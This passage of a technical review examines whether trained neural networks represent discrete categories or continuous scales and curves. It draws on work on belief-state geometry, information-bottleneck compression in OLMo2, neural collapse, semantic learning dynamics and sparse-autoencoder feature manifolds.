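Poggio's theorem covers every efficiently computable function, so it applies equally to networks that use smooth scales and networks that use categories. It also shows only that a decomposition exists. The number of successive steps may grow with the size of the input, so a network with a fixed number of layers may have too few layers. Poggio acknowledges that the structure may not be explicit in a trained network and that training may need many more connections than the final calculation.

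Researchers could test his claim about connections by pruning the feed-forward layers of a transformer. He predicts that they can do this with little loss of accuracy until each neuron's number of connections depends on k and not on the layer's width. He cites evidence that some language models can lose up to 99 per cent of their weights without much damage. Successful pruning would support his claim, but the remaining connections could still carry continuous values.

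### A coarse summary without categories

The Lorenz system shows that a time limit can favour a higher-level description that isn't discrete. It consists of three equations, originally a simplified model of convection in the atmosphere, and it is chaotic, so tiny differences between starting points grow exponentially. The time they take to grow by a factor of about 2.7 is called the Lyapunov time. This growth destroys 1.44 bits of information about the starting point per Lyapunov time, so ten bits of precision are gone after about seven Lyapunov times.

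Finzi and colleagues trained a language model to predict the system 30 Lyapunov times ahead from a starting point given to ten bits. The loss was almost the same when they didn't give the model the starting point. The model had learned roughly how often the system visits each region of space in the long run, a distribution shaped like a butterfly. This distribution is abstract because it leaves out the individual path and applies to almost any starting point, but it is a density over a continuous space. Reducing it to "left wing" and "right wing" would lose the shape of each wing, which the model had also learned. The outputs were ten-bit numbers only because Finzi and colleagues chose that format.

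Another experiment used sequences of eight symbols, in which each symbol's probability depended on the previous symbol. A transformer received the table of these probabilities with some entries hidden. It learned to use the visible entries and to estimate the hidden ones from the sequence so far. Epiplexity was highest when only some entries were hidden, because the transformer then needed both methods. Generating the sequences involved no estimation, so the transformer had to learn extra structure to predict them, and the quantities it estimated were continuous.

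### Graded beliefs about discrete states

Even when the hidden causes are discrete, a good predictor may need continuous variables to track them. Suppose a window is equally likely to be open or shut, and a cold reading is three times as likely when it is open as when it is shut. After one cold reading, the probability that the window is open is 0.75, and after a second independent one it is 0.9. These probabilities are the predictor's belief state. If the predictor rounded 0.75 up to 1 after the first reading, no later evidence could lower the probability.

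Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether transformers represent such beliefs. They generated training data from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a visible symbol at each step. If η is the current list of probabilities for the hidden states, and T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probabilities of emitting symbol x and moving between each pair of states, the updated belief is

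η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾).

One process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. Each belief state is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one hidden state. The possible beliefs form a fractal, with detail at every scale, so no short list of states could reproduce it exactly. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next symbol, then fitted a linear regression from its 64-dimensional activations to the correct beliefs. The regression recovered the fractal. The fit improved during training and remained good when they fitted the regression to only 20 per cent of the data. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fractal collapsed to a point in the centre of the triangle.

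Another process emitted two random bits, then a third that showed whether the first two were different. It has only 36 possible belief states, some of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. The regression recovered these states from the activations of all layers together, but not from the last layer alone. Distances between the recovered beliefs matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) much better than they matched distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). The transformer had therefore kept information that mattered only for later symbols. This process has 36 belief states and the other has a fractal of them, so whether a short list of states is enough depends on the data. No limit on the network is needed to explain the difference.

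Limits in the architecture can still change what a network represents. In *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues found fractals in the intermediate layers that were related to the ideal beliefs but differed from them. They attribute the differences to restrictions on how a transformer can update its beliefs. In this case, limited computation distorted the geometry without reducing it to a few categories.

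Finding beliefs with a regression doesn't show that the network learned them. In experiments with four hidden states, Abdullah X recovered the beliefs with an R² between 0.78 and 0.93, but he did about as well with an untrained transformer. A regression on the last four symbols alone did as well or better. The improvement during training in Shai and colleagues' experiment is harder to explain this way, but it doesn't show that later layers use the beliefs.

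*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the result to two interacting processes. A transformer learned to predict them, and a linear regression recovered a separate belief about each, with an R² of at least 0.992. Separate beliefs can greatly reduce computation. Ten independent processes with three states each have 59,049 joint states, but thirty probabilities are enough to describe the beliefs. The reduction comes from dividing up the problem, and each belief can remain continuous.

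*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that as the language model Qwen3.5-9B processed sequences generated by 40 hidden Markov models, beliefs about those models could be read from its activations. However, Qwen's predictions matched those of a simpler approximation to each process, so it apparently didn't make full use of this information.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) used text that depended on a hidden variable with eight states. A regression recovered a noisier version of the ideal beliefs about that variable. After enough words from the same state, the ideal belief is nearly certain, so its values gather near eight points, one for each state. A histogram could then show eight clusters that come from the inputs, just as a thermometer read only in July and January would show two.

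### Imitating discrete states with continuous motion

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) studied networks that generate sequences instead of predicting them. They trained recurrent networks, with random noise as input, to match the statistics of hidden Markov models, and analysed networks with 150 neurons in detail. Without noise, the activations of such a network always settled at the same point, not at a separate one for each hidden state as you might expect.

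With noise, the activations moved round a closed loop, lingering in some regions and passing quickly between them. In a network that imitated two hidden states, Torre and colleagues found two groups of three neurons that started these fast movements. Silencing these neurons trapped the network in its current region, and doubling their activity made it overshoot the next one, so the network contained something like a switch. But within a slow region, noise gradually moved the activations towards or away from the exit. A label for the region alone would therefore omit information about when the network was likely to leave it.

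Torre and colleagues also trained networks on chains of two to five hidden states, where the extra states divided the same range of output probabilities more finely. As the number of states grew, the networks produced the finer differences by changing how the output layer converted position on the loop into probabilities, without forming more slow regions. The evidence comes from small networks that generated only three symbols.

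### Why finite machines don't settle the question

Finite precision makes every network on a computer discrete in a trivial sense, regardless of its depth or how long it runs. This kind of discreteness is therefore not evidence that limited computing time produces categories.

Having finitely many states also leaves open how those states relate to one another. In the heating network, 18.3 °C and 18.4 °C can have different bit patterns and still produce almost the same valve setting, as they would on a continuous scale. A computer simulating the Lorenz system has finitely many states, so it must eventually return to an earlier one and repeat itself, while the exact equations can produce a path that never repeats. But a list of the states in that cycle would be a poor description of the butterfly shape that the path traces.

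Changing the numerical precision can show whether discrete steps come from rounding or from categories. If the heating network uses only three valve settings at both 16 and 32 bits, the categories come from the network's calculation. If the valve instead moves in many tiny steps that become finer at 32 bits, the network is using a continuous scale and the steps come from the number format.

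## What trained networks discard as size and training vary

If limited networks discard detail (premise 2) and training finds the best way to do it (premise 4), a network should carry less information about its inputs at the end of training than it did partway through, and a small network should carry less than a large one. Researchers have reported the drop during training in several kinds of network, but they disagree about what it means. There is less evidence on how small and large networks compare, and most of it suggests the opposite of the prediction.

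### The dispute over a compression phase

In 2015 Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed that training a deep network amounts to solving the information bottleneck, the trade-off between bits kept about the input and bits kept about what must be predicted. They expected the network to first fit its data, raising I(Z;Y), the information its activations carry about the right answer. It would then discard whatever didn't help with the answer, lowering I(X;Z), the information its activations carry about the input. They thought networks work well on new data because of this second phase.

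Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported both phases in small networks in 2017. They used the binned estimate described earlier, in which two activation patterns count as the same if each neuron's activation falls into the same bin in both. Without bins or noise, I(X;Z) would have been infinite or would hardly have changed during training. The binned estimate can change, but it depends on how the activations are spread out, which the neurons' nonlinear function affects.

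Suppose a neuron computes tanh(wx), where x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and we sort its output into 20 bins of width 0.1. With w = 0.05, all the outputs fall into the two bins next to zero, and the measured information is 1 bit. With w = 1, the outputs spread over 16 bins, and the measured information rises to 4.0 bits. With w = 100, more than 98 per cent of the outputs fall into the two outermost bins, and the measured information drops to 1.2 bits. Growth in the weight alone therefore produces what looks like a fitting phase followed by a compression phase. Anyone who could read the output precisely enough could still work out x. A ReLU neuron's output has no upper limit, so a larger weight spreads its positive outputs over more bins and the measured information keeps rising.

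Andrew Saxe, Yamini Bansal and their colleagues made this objection. They found that the compression phase depended on the nonlinear function, appearing with tanh but generally not with ReLU. Goldfeld and colleagues then concluded that a fall in the binned estimate reflects clustering rather than lost information. So Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had measured a real change in how the activations were arranged.

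### Compression in a large language model

These experiments used simple networks, and their method is impractical for large ones. With 50 bins per neuron, it takes 50 times as much memory as the activations themselves. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, measured compression in language models with a soft-entropy estimator, which replaces the bins with random directions:

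1. Scale every activation to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
2. Pick 100 random directions in the same space.
3. Compute the cosine of the angle between the activation and each of these directions, divide it by a small number ε, and apply the softmax function, which turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The nearest directions get most of the weight.
4. Average the weights over all the activations at a layer. This gives 100 probabilities pᵢ, with entropy −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.
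5. Compute the entropy again using only activations that share a label, such as those at the word "dog". Do this for every label and take the average, weighted by how common each label is.
6. Subtract the second entropy from the first, average over the layers, and divide by log 100, so that the largest possible value is 1.

If the activations for "dog" all point in similar directions and those for other words point elsewhere, the second entropy is much lower than the first, so the estimate is high.

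The label for I(X;Z) is the current token (a word or part of a word) or the last two, three or four tokens. The label for I(Z;Y) is the same number of following tokens. Conklin and colleagues call the ratio I(Z;Y)/I(X;Z) optimality. A value of 1 would mean that the activations carry as much information about the text to come as about the text so far.

They applied the method to checkpoints of OLMo2 7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, using 10,000 samples of C4, a large collection of web text. At first the activations carried more and more information about the following token. Around the time the prediction error began to level off, I(X;Z) started to fall slowly while I(Z;Y) stayed high, so the ratio moved towards 1. This second phase lasted for most of training. The pattern was the same with 50 random directions instead of 100, and with two other datasets.

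The activations for "big" and "large", for example, might come to point in more similar directions because mostly the same words follow both. I(X;Z) would then fall with little loss of information about the next word. That is a mild form of abstraction, but it doesn't require the activations to take only a few values. When the labels were three or four tokens long, I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) both fell. The paper suggests that preceding and following phrases are too similar for a model to compress one without the other.

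Across 47 open models, the ratio also had a correlation of 0.52 with the average score on six benchmarks, whereas I(Z;Y) alone had no significant correlation. The ratio didn't predict how well models followed instructions. These are comparisons between finished models that differ in many ways, so they don't show that compression causes good performance.

### Smaller models compressed less

OLMo2 32B followed the same course as the 7B model, but the 1B model did not. After the first phase its measurements oscillated and drifted slowly away from the ideal ratio. SmolLM2 1.7B, from another family, also failed to approach it. If scarcity drives compression, the smallest models should have compressed the most. (Larger language models also seem to have sharper boundaries between regions of activation space, which is just as awkward for the simple version of the argument.)

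The 1B model did lose detail about context, though, while keeping detail about the current token. A larger share of the information in its activations concerned the current token, and a smaller share concerned the tokens before it. This makes sense if computation is the scarce resource. The residual stream carries the current token from layer to layer without extra computation, while working out what the token means in context takes attention and parameters. So a small network may keep the detail that is easiest to keep, even when a more abstract summary would be more useful.

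Size isn't the only factor. Conklin and colleagues also examined Pythia, a family of models all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. The 1.4B model, trained on about 214 tokens per parameter, compressed, while the 6.9B model, trained on about 43, was still expanding late in training. OLMo2 1B was trained on about 4,000 tokens per parameter. A model may compress only after it has trained on enough data for its size, and a small model may then struggle if the data are too varied for it. But the families also differ in their datasets and training methods, so a proper test would vary size and data separately within one family.

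### What the estimate leaves out

The labels cover at most four tokens, while an activation can depend on 512. Suppose a model learns to add information about the previous paragraph to its activation for "dog". The activations for "dog" will then point in more varied directions, so the entropy within that label will rise and the estimate of I(X;Z) will fall. The model would appear to be compressing its input while representing more of it. Part of the fall in OLMo2 7B may therefore come from the model replacing one kind of information with another. The paper treats whatever the labels don't explain as a residual, which probably contains finer distinctions of context.

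Using short labels for X also weakens the bound. When X is the full preceding text, I(Z;Y) can't exceed I(X;Z), because all the information the activations carry about the next token comes from that text. This no longer holds when X is only the current token, since earlier tokens also help predict the next one. Even for the full text, I(Z;Y) = I(X;Z) is a looser limit than the true information bottleneck bound, which Conklin and colleagues couldn't compute for large vocabularies. A ratio close to 1 is therefore weaker evidence of optimal compression than it sounds.

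The estimator also discards the length of each activation and barely responds to small changes in direction. For a layer 5,120 neurons wide, the method sets ε to about 0.0046, so turning an activation by two degrees typically changes each of its 100 weights by only about a tenth. With 100 directions, the estimate also can't exceed 6.6 bits, while identifying one of 50,000 equally likely tokens takes 15.6 bits. The highest value of I(X;Z) for single tokens in any finished open model was 0.15, or about 1 bit. Conklin and colleagues say they are comparing models on a fixed sample, not measuring their true entropy. Their results show that activations rearrange on a broad scale during training, but not how much fine detail survives.

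### Language models and human categories

The concepts a network keeps could still resemble human categories. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 models with three classic psychology datasets, published by Eleanor Rosch in 1973 and 1975 and by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg in 1978. Together, the datasets contain 1,049 items in 34 categories, with people's ratings of how typical each item is of its category, such as how much more typical a robin is of birds than a bat is.

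The first measure compares the human categories with clusters of each model's representations of the items, found using k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of clusters. The score is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. It averaged about 0.45 for the models' input embeddings, which represent words without any context, and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, as high as or higher than models a hundred times its size. Even Word2Vec and GloVe, which predate modern language models, came close to the newer models' best scores.

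For the second measure, typicality, they correlated the human ratings with the similarity between each item's representation and that of its category's name. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most models of the kind used in chatbots. The layers that separated the categories best matched the ratings less closely than the input embeddings did. This could mean that the models discard some of the detail within a category, which would fit premise 3, but a model could also represent typicality in many other ways than by similarity to the category's name.

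The third measure was a combined cost,

I(X;C) + β · (average squared distance from each item to the centre of its cluster),

where X is the item, C is its cluster, and β is 1. With ten equally large clusters, for example, I(X;C) is log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. The models' clusters always had a lower cost than the human categories, from which Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress more aggressively than people do. But this comparison favours the models, because k-means chooses its clusters to make exactly these squared distances small, while people choose their categories for other reasons. The cost also didn't correlate with performance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

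The results show that much of what people group together also lies close together in these models, including quite small ones. This agreement with human categories doesn't show that the representations are discrete, since k-means always returns the requested number of clusters, even from evenly spread points.

### When image classifiers collapse their classes

Image classifiers provide the clearest case of a network forming discrete clusters. In 2020 Vardan Papyan, X.Y. Han and David Donoho kept training classifiers that already labelled every training image correctly, and found a pattern they called neural collapse. In the last layer before the output, the activations for images of the same class converged on a single point, the class average. The class averages also spread out until each was equally far from all the others. With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class averages,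 measured from the overall average, approaches −1/(K − 1). For ten classes, the angle is about 96 degrees. In a fully collapsed network, cats would be no closer to dogs than to lorries, so the activations in this layer would contain little information beyond the label.

The categories come from the labels, which assign every image to exactly one class. A shortage of capacity or training doesn't explain the collapse, because these networks have enough capacity to fit every training image and they collapse when trained for longer than necessary.

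The collapse also preserves some detail. In 2023 Yongyi Yang, Jacob Steinhardt and Wei Hu merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, into five pairs and trained a network on the five merged labels until its activations appeared to have collapsed. They then ran a clustering algorithm on the small differences that remained within each merged class and recovered the original ten classes with about 93 per cent accuracy. The representation still contained distinctions that were absent from the training labels, even though it was almost perfectly discrete by the statistical test.

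Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal provide a reason why this detail can survive. For a network that learns to classify by minimising the usual cross-entropy loss, they show that the average loss is the sum of three parts:

- a constant that depends only on how ambiguous the inputs are;
- I(X;Y) − I(Z;Y), the information about the class that the activations have lost;
- the error that the output layer makes in turning the activations into class probabilities.

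None of these parts penalises I(X;Z), so the loss corresponds to the information bottleneck in the limit where the penalty on information about the input goes to zero. With ten classes, the activations need at most 3.3 bits about the class, but the loss does not push them to discard other information about the input. Common additions to training can do so. For example, dropout adds noise, and the network can then reduce its errors by moving different classes further apart.

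They also tested their theory of category learning on handwritten digits. After training, the activations were most sensitive to changes in images near the boundaries between digit categories, as the theory predicts. In earlier experiments, they found that this sensitivity builds up gradually from layer to layer. So we can infer little about the earlier layers from neural collapse in the last one.

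### Why broad distinctions come first

Limiting training is another way a network can end up with coarse categories. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) sought to explain why children tend to learn broad distinctions, such as animals versus plants, before fine ones. They studied a linear network with two layers of weights, which is simple enough to solve exactly.

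In one of their examples, the network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four share one property, the animals can move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own, such as flying or petals. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits the table of items and properties into independent patterns called modes, each with a strength s. The first mode contains what all four items share and has s = √7, or 2.65. The second separates animals from plants, with s = √3, or 1.73. The last two separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose, each with s = 1. Broad distinctions are stronger because they involve more items and properties.

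Let p and q be how strongly the first and second layers carry a mode. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes them at the rates

τ dp/dt = q(s − pq) and τ dq/dt = p(s − pq),

where τ sets the speed of learning. Each layer learns in proportion to what the other already carries, so a mode that starts small grows slowly at first. If p and q start out equal, their product a = pq obeys

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

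While a is small, it grows exponentially at a rate of 2s/τ, so stronger modes grow faster. Starting from a₀, a mode reaches half its final strength after

t = (τ/2s) · ln(s/a₀ − 1).

With a₀ = 0.0001, this time is 1.9τ for what all four items share, 2.8τ for animals versus plants, and 4.6τ for the two finest distinctions. At 3.5τ the network has learned 91 per cent of the difference between animals and plants but only 10 per cent of the difference between the canary and the salmon. Its output for "can fly" is then 0.53 for the canary and 0.43 for the salmon, while the correct values are 1 and 0. If training stopped at this point, the network would give nearly the same outputs for the two animals.

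This result requires more than one layer of weights. With a single layer, the equation is τ db/dt = s − b, and every mode that starts near zero reaches half its strength after about 0.69τ, however strong it is. Saxe and colleagues show that when the data form a deeper family tree, the learning time in the two-layer network grows exponentially with each level down the tree.

Too little structure in the data can also remove a category altogether. Suppose that a category of K_o items and K_f properties is hidden among N_o items and N_f properties. Saxe and colleagues define its coherence as

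SNR · K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f),

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is high if the category's properties are much more common inside it than outside. The network doesn't learn a category at all if its coherence is 1 or less. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties has a coherence of 1.26, so the network can learn it. One of 30 items and 30 properties has a coherence of 0.71 and is lost in the noise.

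This is the best support so far for premise 4, because ordinary training produces the broad categories without anyone searching for an optimal code. But the coarse stage ends if training continues and the finer distinctions are strong enough to learn. The learned categories are also graded, with more typical birds lying further towards the bird end of the axis that separates birds from fish.

The branching also comes from the data. If the items were the twelve months and their properties changed smoothly through the year, the modes would be waves, and the network would learn the slowest ones first. Halfway through training, it would represent June as close to July and far from December, but with no boundaries between seasons. A short training run makes a representation coarser, and whether the result has categories depends on whether the data do.

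A real language model shows a similar order in at least one respect. Shani and colleagues examined 57 checkpoints of OLMo-7B and found that its agreement with human categories rose from almost nothing to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps, then improved only slowly. Meanwhile, the layer with the best agreement moved from layer 29 to layer 23. They scored only one level of categories, so this doesn't test whether finer categories came later.

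### Discrete codes in small world models

Unlike these experiments, *Harnessing Discrete Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Meyer, White and Machado, 2023) tested whether giving a network a discrete code helps when capacity is short. The networks were world models, which predict what will happen next when an agent acts. The agent moved around small grid worlds, which it saw as images. In the hardest one, it had to pick up a key and open a door.

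They first trained a separate network, an autoencoder, to summarise each image, and then stopped training it. One type of autoencoder produced ordinary continuous activations, and another produced continuous activations that were mostly zero. A third, the vector-quantised autoencoder, replaced parts of its summary with the nearest entries in a learned list. The world model then learned to predict the next summary from the current one and the agent's action. To test the world model, they compared where the agent went over 30 steps in the real grid with where the model predicted the agent would go.

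When the world model was large, all the codes worked equally well. As it shrank, predictions from the continuous codes worsened faster than predictions from the discrete one. The small models with continuous codes mainly failed on rare events, such as picking up the key or passing through a gap in a wall. This roughly fits the argument from scarcity, since discreteness helped only when capacity was limited.

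A further experiment by Meyer and colleagues complicates this explanation. They wrote the same discrete autoencoder's output in two ways. Each chosen entry appeared either as a list of 64 continuous numbers or as a list of 64 zeros and ones, with a single 1 marking its place. Both versions have the same finite number of possible values and carry the same information, but the world models that used zeros and ones were far more accurate. Limiting the number of values was therefore not enough to produce the benefit, which seems to come from the binary, sparse format. This fits the earlier argument that a later layer can combine on-off features more easily, though the experiment doesn't show whether binary values or sparsity matters more.

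A related experiment suggests that sparsity accounts for part of the discrete code's benefit. Agents learned to reach a goal in worlds whose layout changed from time to time. In the world with a door, agents with the discrete code earned an average reward of 1,324 per layout, compared with 1,033 for the sparse continuous code and 866 for the ordinary continuous code.

The grid worlds also favour discrete codes, because the agent is always on a particular square and either has the key or doesn't. A continuous setting, such as a robot arm reaching for a cup, would be a harder test. Since the researchers built the discrete code into the autoencoder, the results show that such a code can help a small network, but not that a small network would develop one by itself.

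## Whether features are switches, scales or curves

A feature in a trained network might be a switch, either on or off. It might be a scale, with one direction in activation space and a strength that varies. Or it might be a curve, such as a circle representing the days of the week, which needs at least two directions and encodes information as position along the curve. The argument from scarcity predicts switches, but researchers mostly argue about the other two. Some hold that every activation is a sum of separate directions from a single fixed list. Others hold that many concepts lie along curves or surfaces, called manifolds, and that a list of directions only splits each one into pieces.

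### A unique list of directions

Peng and colleagues postulate that every representation is exactly the kind of sum an SAE looks for. It combines M fixed directions, a₁ to a_M, with strengths that are never negative, and at most K strengths are above zero for any one input. The directions must also not cancel one another, so that the sum determines the strengths. Peng and colleagues call these features atomic.

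Their uniqueness theorem includes the result mentioned earlier, that a smaller exact dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many features per input. It also shows that any alternative dictionary, whatever its size, needs K or more features for at least one input, and that an alternative with the same size and K is the same dictionary in a different order. The theorem still allows larger dictionaries that use K or more features for some inputs.

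The theorem assumes graded features. For every set of K features, the strengths that occur together must vary so freely that no finite number of lower-dimensional slices contains them all. On-off features fail this condition, as do features with any finite number of levels. For example, if features 1 and 2 are always at full strength when active, their joint contribution is always a₁ + a₂, and a rival dictionary could store that sum as a single entry. On-off features might still have a unique dictionary, but proving it would take a different theorem. So although the atomic theory comes closest to a finite vocabulary, its main theorem applies only if each feature's strength varies continuously.

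The recovery principle concerns SAEs with far fewer entries than there are atoms. Let p_i be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms except the m most common. If an SAE of size m has a nearly optimal error and the right number of active features, it approximately recovers every atom with

p_i ≥ C · T(m),

where C doesn't depend on the size of the SAE. Common atoms therefore come first. The guarantee is weak, however. If the i-th most common atom is active on a share of inputs proportional to 1/i², the guaranteed number of atoms grows only as √m, so quadrupling the dictionary doubles it. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more atoms than this.

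### What happens as the dictionary grows

If the principle holds, many features in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one, SAEs trained on different data should share features, and large enough SAEs should contain both broad features and their narrower subtypes. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, two models that turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained the SAEs on representations of 90 million texts and counted two features as a match if the cosine of the angle between their directions was at least 0.7.

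For SAEs with 4,096 entries, 73 per cent of the Gemini features and 69 per cent of the Nemotron features had a match in all five larger SAEs. When Peng and colleagues compared how strongly features responded to the same texts, the figures were 60 and 66 per cent. In one of their simulations, which was built to contain atoms, 92 to 99 per cent of features persisted by this measure, even with a stricter threshold of 0.8. The real models therefore fit the theory only partly. The features that didn't persist could be mixtures of atoms or belong to something that isn't made of atoms.

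To test the second prediction, they trained SAEs with 16,384 entries on five sets of texts, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Between 26 and 59 per cent of features matched across pairs of datasets. For principal component analysis, the median match rate was 1 per cent and the highest was 15 per cent. This is good evidence that SAE directions depend less on the particular dataset than principal components do.

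The third prediction concerns feature splitting, in which several narrower features in a larger SAE replace a broad feature in a smaller one. Peng and colleagues expected broad features to return eventually as SAEs grew, and in some cases they did. This matters because splitting had seemed to show that there is no natural set of features, since a larger SAE would always divide them further. In the Gemini SAE with 512 entries, one feature responded to at least 88 per cent of the test words in each of four groups, those beginning with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 entries, the broadest feature responded to only 24 per cent of the "ab" words, and other features had taken over most of them. With 131,072 entries, a feature for "a" again responded to at least 93 per cent of each group, alongside separate features for the two-letter beginnings.

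They explain this with three atoms, for "pet", "cat" and "dog". An SAE with one entry available for them stores a mixture that responds to both animals. With two entries, its best option is to store "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", so no entry responds to pets in general. With three, it can store each atom separately. But the dip disappeared when they allowed the small SAEs as many active features per text as the largest ones. Splitting may therefore result mainly from the limit researchers put on the SAE, in which case it is weak evidence of how finely the network distinguishes concepts.

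### Concepts that lie along curves

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied the open language model Llama 3.1 8B. They gave it sentences that differed in one quantity, such as "Today it's 45 degrees Fahrenheit outside", and recorded the activation at the last word in layer 19. The activations for 150 temperatures lay along a line, as did those for 99 ages. Weekdays formed a circle, years a helix, and about 900 colours a bowl-shaped surface on which the hues were arranged in a circle.

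The lines fit both accounts, because an atom with a graded strength also produces a line. The circle and the bowl are harder to explain with a list of independent directions. The choice of concepts also matters. Bhalla and colleagues deliberately picked quantities that vary continuously, but most subjects of text, such as tennis or tax law, have no obvious scale.

A shape in a plot might play no part in the model's calculations, so they also ran a steering test. They divided the temperature readings into five to ten ranges and averaged the activations in each. They then took five to ten evenly spaced points on the straight line from each average to the next. For each point, they shifted the activation of a fixed sentence by the matching amount, ran the remaining layers, and recorded the probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "burning". The probabilities changed smoothly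 and in the expected order. The same happened with other concepts, including when they moved from Wednesday to Thursday.

This is evidence against switches, at least for these concepts in this layer. People use "warm" loosely, so a good predictor should shift its probability gradually anyway. The weekday result is stronger evidence because there is no day between Wednesday and Thursday. However, Bhalla and colleagues only plot the curves and don't measure their steepness, for example by the share of the change that falls in the steepest tenth of each path.

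Engels, Michaud and colleagues had found the circles earlier, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). By intervening on the circles for weekdays and months, they showed that language models use them to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters already in the line along a curve. Attention then transforms the curve to estimate how much room is left, and the model uses this estimate to decide whether to start a new line. So a curve and a yes-or-no decision can be successive steps in one calculation, and whether researchers find a scale or a switch may depend on the layer they examine.

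### How an SAE cuts a curve into patches

An SAE can represent a curve in two ways. In what Bhalla and colleagues call capture, the same few entries are active everywhere on the curve, and their strengths give the position. In tiling, different entries respond to different stretches of the curve. An SAE could capture a circle with four entries, pointing up, down, left and right. Opposite directions need separate entries because strengths can't be negative.

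Sparsity favours tiling. If the circle has a radius of 1 and the SAE's penalty is the sum of its strengths, the four entries can reproduce every point exactly, and so can eight or 24 evenly spaced entries. But the smallest sum that does so averages 1.27 over the circle with four entries, 1.05 with eight and 1.01 with 24. Each of the 24 entries is active over 30 degrees. If the circle represented the calendar, that would be about a month, and a researcher might reasonably label one of the entries "January". But the boundaries of "January" would come from the SAE's penalty, because the circle has no gaps.

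Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small SAEs on a circle and found this kind of tiling. They then asked what it would do to large dictionaries, which have to divide their entries among many features. A switch needs only one entry, while a curve may keep improving slightly with each extra one. In their model, the i-th most common feature is active on a share of inputs proportional to i^−(1+α), and n entries reduce the loss on a curve to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, the number of features that N entries find grows only as

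N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary a thousand times larger finds about 126 times as many features. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million entries used most of them on a single common curve and found only 3 million features.

But tiling mostly stopped when the points also varied in their distance from the centre. SAEs then used about two entries for each dimension and gained little from more. This is probably because an SAE entry becomes active when the activation reaches far enough in a certain direction. With a threshold of 0.97, an entry is active within about 14 degrees of that direction at a radius of 1, within about 61 degrees at a radius of 2, and nowhere at a radius of 0.5, so one threshold can't mark out a fixed stretch of the circle. Michaud and colleagues think varying distances are more realistic and note that Engels and colleagues saw them in a language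 model. They leave open whether real SAEs waste entries on this scale.

In Llama, Bhalla and colleagues found something between capture and tiling. They trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 and checked how well a few entries could reconstruct each curve. The reconstruction kept improving as they added entries, even when there were many more entries than dimensions that the curve occupied. Entries responded to overlapping stretches of the curve, and their responses rose and fell smoothly. Most SAEs had some features for particular decades and others for years with the same last digit. For weekdays, different features responded most strongly to different days.

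Michaud and colleagues also looked for tiling in Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. They measured the angle between each entry and its nearest neighbour and found that few were nearly parallel. This test could miss coarse tiling. Seven entries spaced evenly around a circle would divide it into seven apparent categories, but neighbouring entries would be 51 degrees apart, with a cosine of only 0.62.

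So a list of SAE features can't show by itself whether a network has categories. An SAE has to describe everything with separate entries, and the penalty on active features tends to make each entry narrow. An entry labelled "the 1980s" could reflect a real division in the network or a stretch of a continuous curve. To tell which, a researcher has to examine the activations between neighbouring entries or intervene on them.

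### SAEs on random networks

Features that are easy to interpret need not come from anything the network has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs trained on normal Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to SAEs trained on versions of those models with random weights. The random weights were either those the model had before training or random numbers similar in size to the trained weights.

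Heap and colleagues automatically scored 100 features from each SAE. A language model reads examples of text that activate a feature and writes an explanation. It then sees new examples with certain words highlighted and judges, using only the explanation, whether those words activate the feature. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped across the layers. The gap between trained and random versions was wider for the smallest models. As a control, they gave the model a fresh random vector each time a word appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation, and the scores fell close to chance.

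A network with random weights still gives similar activations to repeated uses of the same word. Words are also sparse, since any one sentence contains very few of the words in a language. An SAE can therefore find a clear feature for "Tuesday" even if the network has learned nothing about days.

Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In trained models the spread increased with depth, so later features were less tied to single words. In random models the features stayed specific to one or a few words. A feature that responds to many different words for the same thing is therefore better evidence of learned abstraction than one that merely has a clear explanation.

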